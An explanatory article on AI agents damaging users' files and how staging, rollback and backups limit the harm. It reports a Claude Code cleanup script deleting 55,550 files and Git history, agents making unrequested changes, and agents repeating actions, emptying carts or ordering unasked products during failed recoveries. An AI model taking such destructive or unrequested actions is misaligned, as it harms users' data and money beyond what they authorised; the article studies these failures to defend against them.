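The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to folders somewhere else. These led back to the live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so Claude Code wrote a cleanup script. Its safeguard for linked folders protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. The script followed the links and deleted the originals.

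It removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live. It removed about 540 files a second, so even someone watching the screen could hardly have stopped it in time.

Git can normally restore deleted files, but it keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script deleted most of that folder too. The index of tracked files survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the files' stored contents and the record of earlier versions were gone. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub, which would have kept a copy on another company's servers.

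The case also shows that letting an agent work on a copy doesn't always protect the originals. This agent was working on a copy, but the copy contained links to the original files. A video project may well have similar links to footage on another drive. The user can guard against this by checking the copy for links before handing it over, or by making the footage read-only.

A backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. An agent can probably delete anything the user could delete without entering another password, including Git's history and the automatic copies that Premiere keeps by default in a folder beside the project. Gemini CLI keeps its snapshots in the user's home folder. They would survive the loss of the project, but not a command that deleted the home folder, like the one with the misread tilde.

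A drive that the user unplugs before the agent starts meets this requirement. So does an online backup service that keeps old versions, provided the agent can't log in and delete them. A synchronised folder alone doesn't, because it may copy the deletion. The user should also restore a project from the backup at least once, because backups can fail unnoticed. According to TV4, this happened to Mastiff's backup before the Swedish season was lost.

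### Holding changes back with YoloFS

A backup lets the user repair the real project after the agent has changed it. YoloFS, the experimental file system discussed earlier, instead keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

Suppose an agent has to add 12 captions to a project stored in a single file. The harness runs the agent's commands inside YoloFS, where the user's files appear as usual. When a script opens the project for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the script edits the copy. The edited version then appears at the usual path for the next command, so the agent can continue as if it had changed the original.

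When a script deletes a recording, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps it on the disk. When a script renames one, YoloFS notes the new name without copying the contents, which saves a lot of time with a 50-gigabyte file. A journal lists each change in order.

After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version, so the agent can go back to it if the rollback was a mistake.

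When the job is finished, the user reviews the overall changes and can commit them to the real files, abort to discard them all, or leave them in staging and decide later. The agent can't commit or abort the changes itself.

Now suppose the agent adds the captions with one command and, without being asked, changes a title's font with the next. YoloFS then has three versions of the project:

| Version | Captions | Title font |
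|---|---|---|
| Before the job | None | Original |
| After the first command | 12 | Original |
| After the second command | 12 | Changed |

If the agent added the captions and then changed the font in a separate step, it can return to the version the user wants, with the captions but not the wrong font. But if a single script made both changes, there is no such version to return to. YoloFS keeps or discards the file as a whole, so the user must accept the wrong font along with the captions or lose both.

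The user also has to notice the font. For plain text, YoloFS can show the lines that changed. For a video project, the user needs to see which captions, titles and cuts changed. The editing app could show this by opening both versions, but it would have to run inside YoloFS too to see the staged version. YoloFS works only on Linux, which rules out Final Cut Pro and Premiere, though DaVinci Resolve and Kdenlive have Linux versions.

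Even with staging, the project should stay closed until the review is over. If the user edits the original while the agent works, committing the agent's version would presumably overwrite those edits.

### Can an agent spot its own damage?

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on the 11 tasks in which an ordinary command silently damages files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten. With it, the original files were safe in all 11, and in eight the agent noticed the damage and went back to the earlier snapshot without help. In one of those eight, a program meant to check code for mistakes deleted two files. The agent identified the deletion as unusual for such a program and reversed it.

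In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source files to a new folder for release and then deleted the originals, which the agent took to be normal for a release. The other two overwrote settings with plausible values. The user could still have rejected all three sets of changes during the review.

The caption example is more like those three failures than the eight successes. The agent noticed deleted files because nothing in the task explained them. In a caption job, the project file is supposed to change, so its name on the list would not indicate a problem, and the wrong font would probably go unnoticed. The test was also small. Eight successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate of about 39% to 94%, and each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so any damage was easy to see.

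Staging didn't disrupt ordinary work. On the same 112 routine tasks used to measure interruptions, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it. In a longer test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary file system, except that committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the code is public, so others can repeat them.

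YoloFS would probably have saved the 48,218 files if it had been available for Windows. It covers the whole disk, so it would have staged the deletions wherever the junctions led. When reviewing what should have been a small repair, the developer would have seen some 55,000 deleted files.

### Changes outside the disk

An agent may change more than files. It might add captions to a video and then mark the video as captioned in the production company's database. If the user restores only the video project, the database will still list the video as captioned, though the captions are gone.

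*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rolls back an agent's files and running programs together. It saves "statepoints", each of which covers the files, the programs and the agent's position in the sequence of calls to outside services. The files and programs have to be inside a sandbox so that Planarian can pause and save them as a unit.

Planarian can't pause an outside database in the same way, so it prepares to reverse each change. If the agent changes 12 entries from "no captions" to "captioned", for example, Planarian saves the old entries, makes the change and records which entries it affected, all in one step that either succeeds completely or does nothing. To roll back, it writes the old values back.

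Planarian reverses the most recent change first. If an entry went from "no captions" to "draft" and then to "captioned", it restores "draft" and then "no captions". Reversing the changes in the opposite order would leave the entry as "draft".

After a rollback, Planarian shows the agent which state it is now in and what happened after earlier attempts from that state. The agent then has a record that it added the captions and that they are now gone, which avoids the problem that could arise when Claude Code restores conversations and files separately.

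The prototype can reverse changes only to databases that use SQL, a common database language. It blocks any request that it can't reverse, which is safe but would stop an agent from emailing a client, for example. Its guarantee also holds only if nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague corrected one of the 12 entries after the agent's change, restoring the old values could erase the correction.

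Guo and colleagues report that Planarian added 1–3% to the time taken by system and database tasks. They also report a fifteenfold improvement in an agent's score in a Mario game, where the agent could retry from a saved position. This result is weak evidence of how well agents would edit documents.

Planarian addresses a harder problem than YoloFS, so its protection is weaker. YoloFS keeps the real project unchanged until the user agrees, whereas Planarian lets the agent change the database and reverses the changes later. By then, a colleague may have seen "captioned" and sent the video to the client.

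### What stays lost

Zhong and colleagues also recorded whether users recovered their data in the public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the remaining 40%, users couldn't get everything back. They lost all of the affected data in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%.

Public reports overrepresent disasters, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. But most of these reports came from programmers. Video editors seldom use version control, so they might recover less.

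Even a perfect backup can't undo some of an agent's actions, such as uploading a video or making a payment. Restoring files can also lead the agent to pay again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found duplicate transactions in all ten of their trials with restored checkpoints.

Few systems try to deal with this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. The survey covered agents that carry information from one session to the next, so the count doesn't measure how well agents protect users' files. It also combines correcting an agent's memory with reversing an outside action, which is much harder. Presumably well under 27 can reverse outside actions.

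### When the repair does the damage

An agent can also do harm while recovering from its own error. Suppose a script adds captions to an open project one at a time and crashes after the 120th of 200. The agent fixes the bug and runs the script again from the start. The project now has 320 captions, 120 of them duplicates.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents repeat instructions after their code fails partway through. They used 13,988 recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for shopping, email and payments. They found 1,897 pieces of code that had failed after issuing at least one instruction to change something. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same instructions again.

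They examined a sample of 200 such failures and confirmed from the apps' databases that 145 had left a job partly done. Of the 143 whose outcome they could determine, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After weighting the sample to match all the recordings, they estimate that 24.6% of partly completed failures lead to a harmful recovery, with an uncertainty range of 15.6% to 34.4%. As a share of all tasks, the figure would be much lower.

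In 20 of the 30 harmful recoveries, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four, it deleted the user's data, in some cases by emptying a shopping cart that had existed before the job began. In the other six, it did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In all 30 cases, the harm was still there when the agent stopped.

Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and older models such as GPT-4o produced many of them. One small open model produced more than half of the cases, and other models from 2025 and 2026 produced only five. The rate for current agents could therefore be quite different, and nobody seems to have measured it for project files.

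One safeguard is for the harness to detect repeated actions. Trofimov and Novikov tried a simple rule for this, which caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, since a first wrong order isn't a repeat. Another is to number each action and refuse to run the same number twice. In a small trial this made no detectable difference, because the model gave the repeated action a new number.

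Comparing the contents of the actions would have caught more duplicates, but it would also have flagged many repeated actions that the task required. Captions pose the same problem, because an interview may contain the caption "Yes" a dozen times, and a harness that refused to add the same words twice would leave gaps. Comparing both words and times would work better, but it would miss a duplicate if the agent corrected the times on its second attempt.

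For captions, it is simpler to prevent a crash from leaving a partial set in the original file. The script can add all 200 captions to a copy and replace the original only when it has finished. If it crashes, the agent deletes the copy and starts again from the original. An agent that works through the app can't always use a copy, so it should count the captions in the timeline before it tries again.

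### Who pays for lost data

If the data can't be recovered, the user may want compensation. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will soon treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Article 6 lets people claim compensation for the destruction or corruption of data. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the maker was careless.

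The directive leaves out most of the losses that concern people who edit video for a living. Only individuals can claim, and Article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes, which the directive's introductory text says includes data used only partly for work. A parent could have a claim for losing a film of a child's birthday. The exclusion would rule out a claim by a freelance editor who loses a client's project, and probably one by a hobbyist who earns a little money from a video channel.

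The new rules also apply only to products that a company puts on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so they would not cover any of the incidents described here. Because companies update agents every few weeks, courts may have to decide when an older agent has changed enough to count as a new product.

Even a parent with a valid claim might receive little. The directive compensates for financial loss, and according to its introductory text, there may be none if the person can get the data back for free, for example from a backup. A court can also reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, which might matter to someone who had switched off every approval prompt. But courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which would help a user whose only evidence is the agent's apology.

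Agent makers use their terms to shift responsibility towards users, as Anthropic does on its safety page for Cowork. Under the directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so a statement like this wouldn't defeat a valid claim on its own. A court might still consider the company's warnings when deciding how safe users could expect the product to be.

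Professional users have to rely on other law, mainly contract and negligence law, which varies between countries and usually gives the maker's terms more weight. A freelance editor might have no right to compensation from the agent's maker for the lost project and still have to deliver a finished video to their client.
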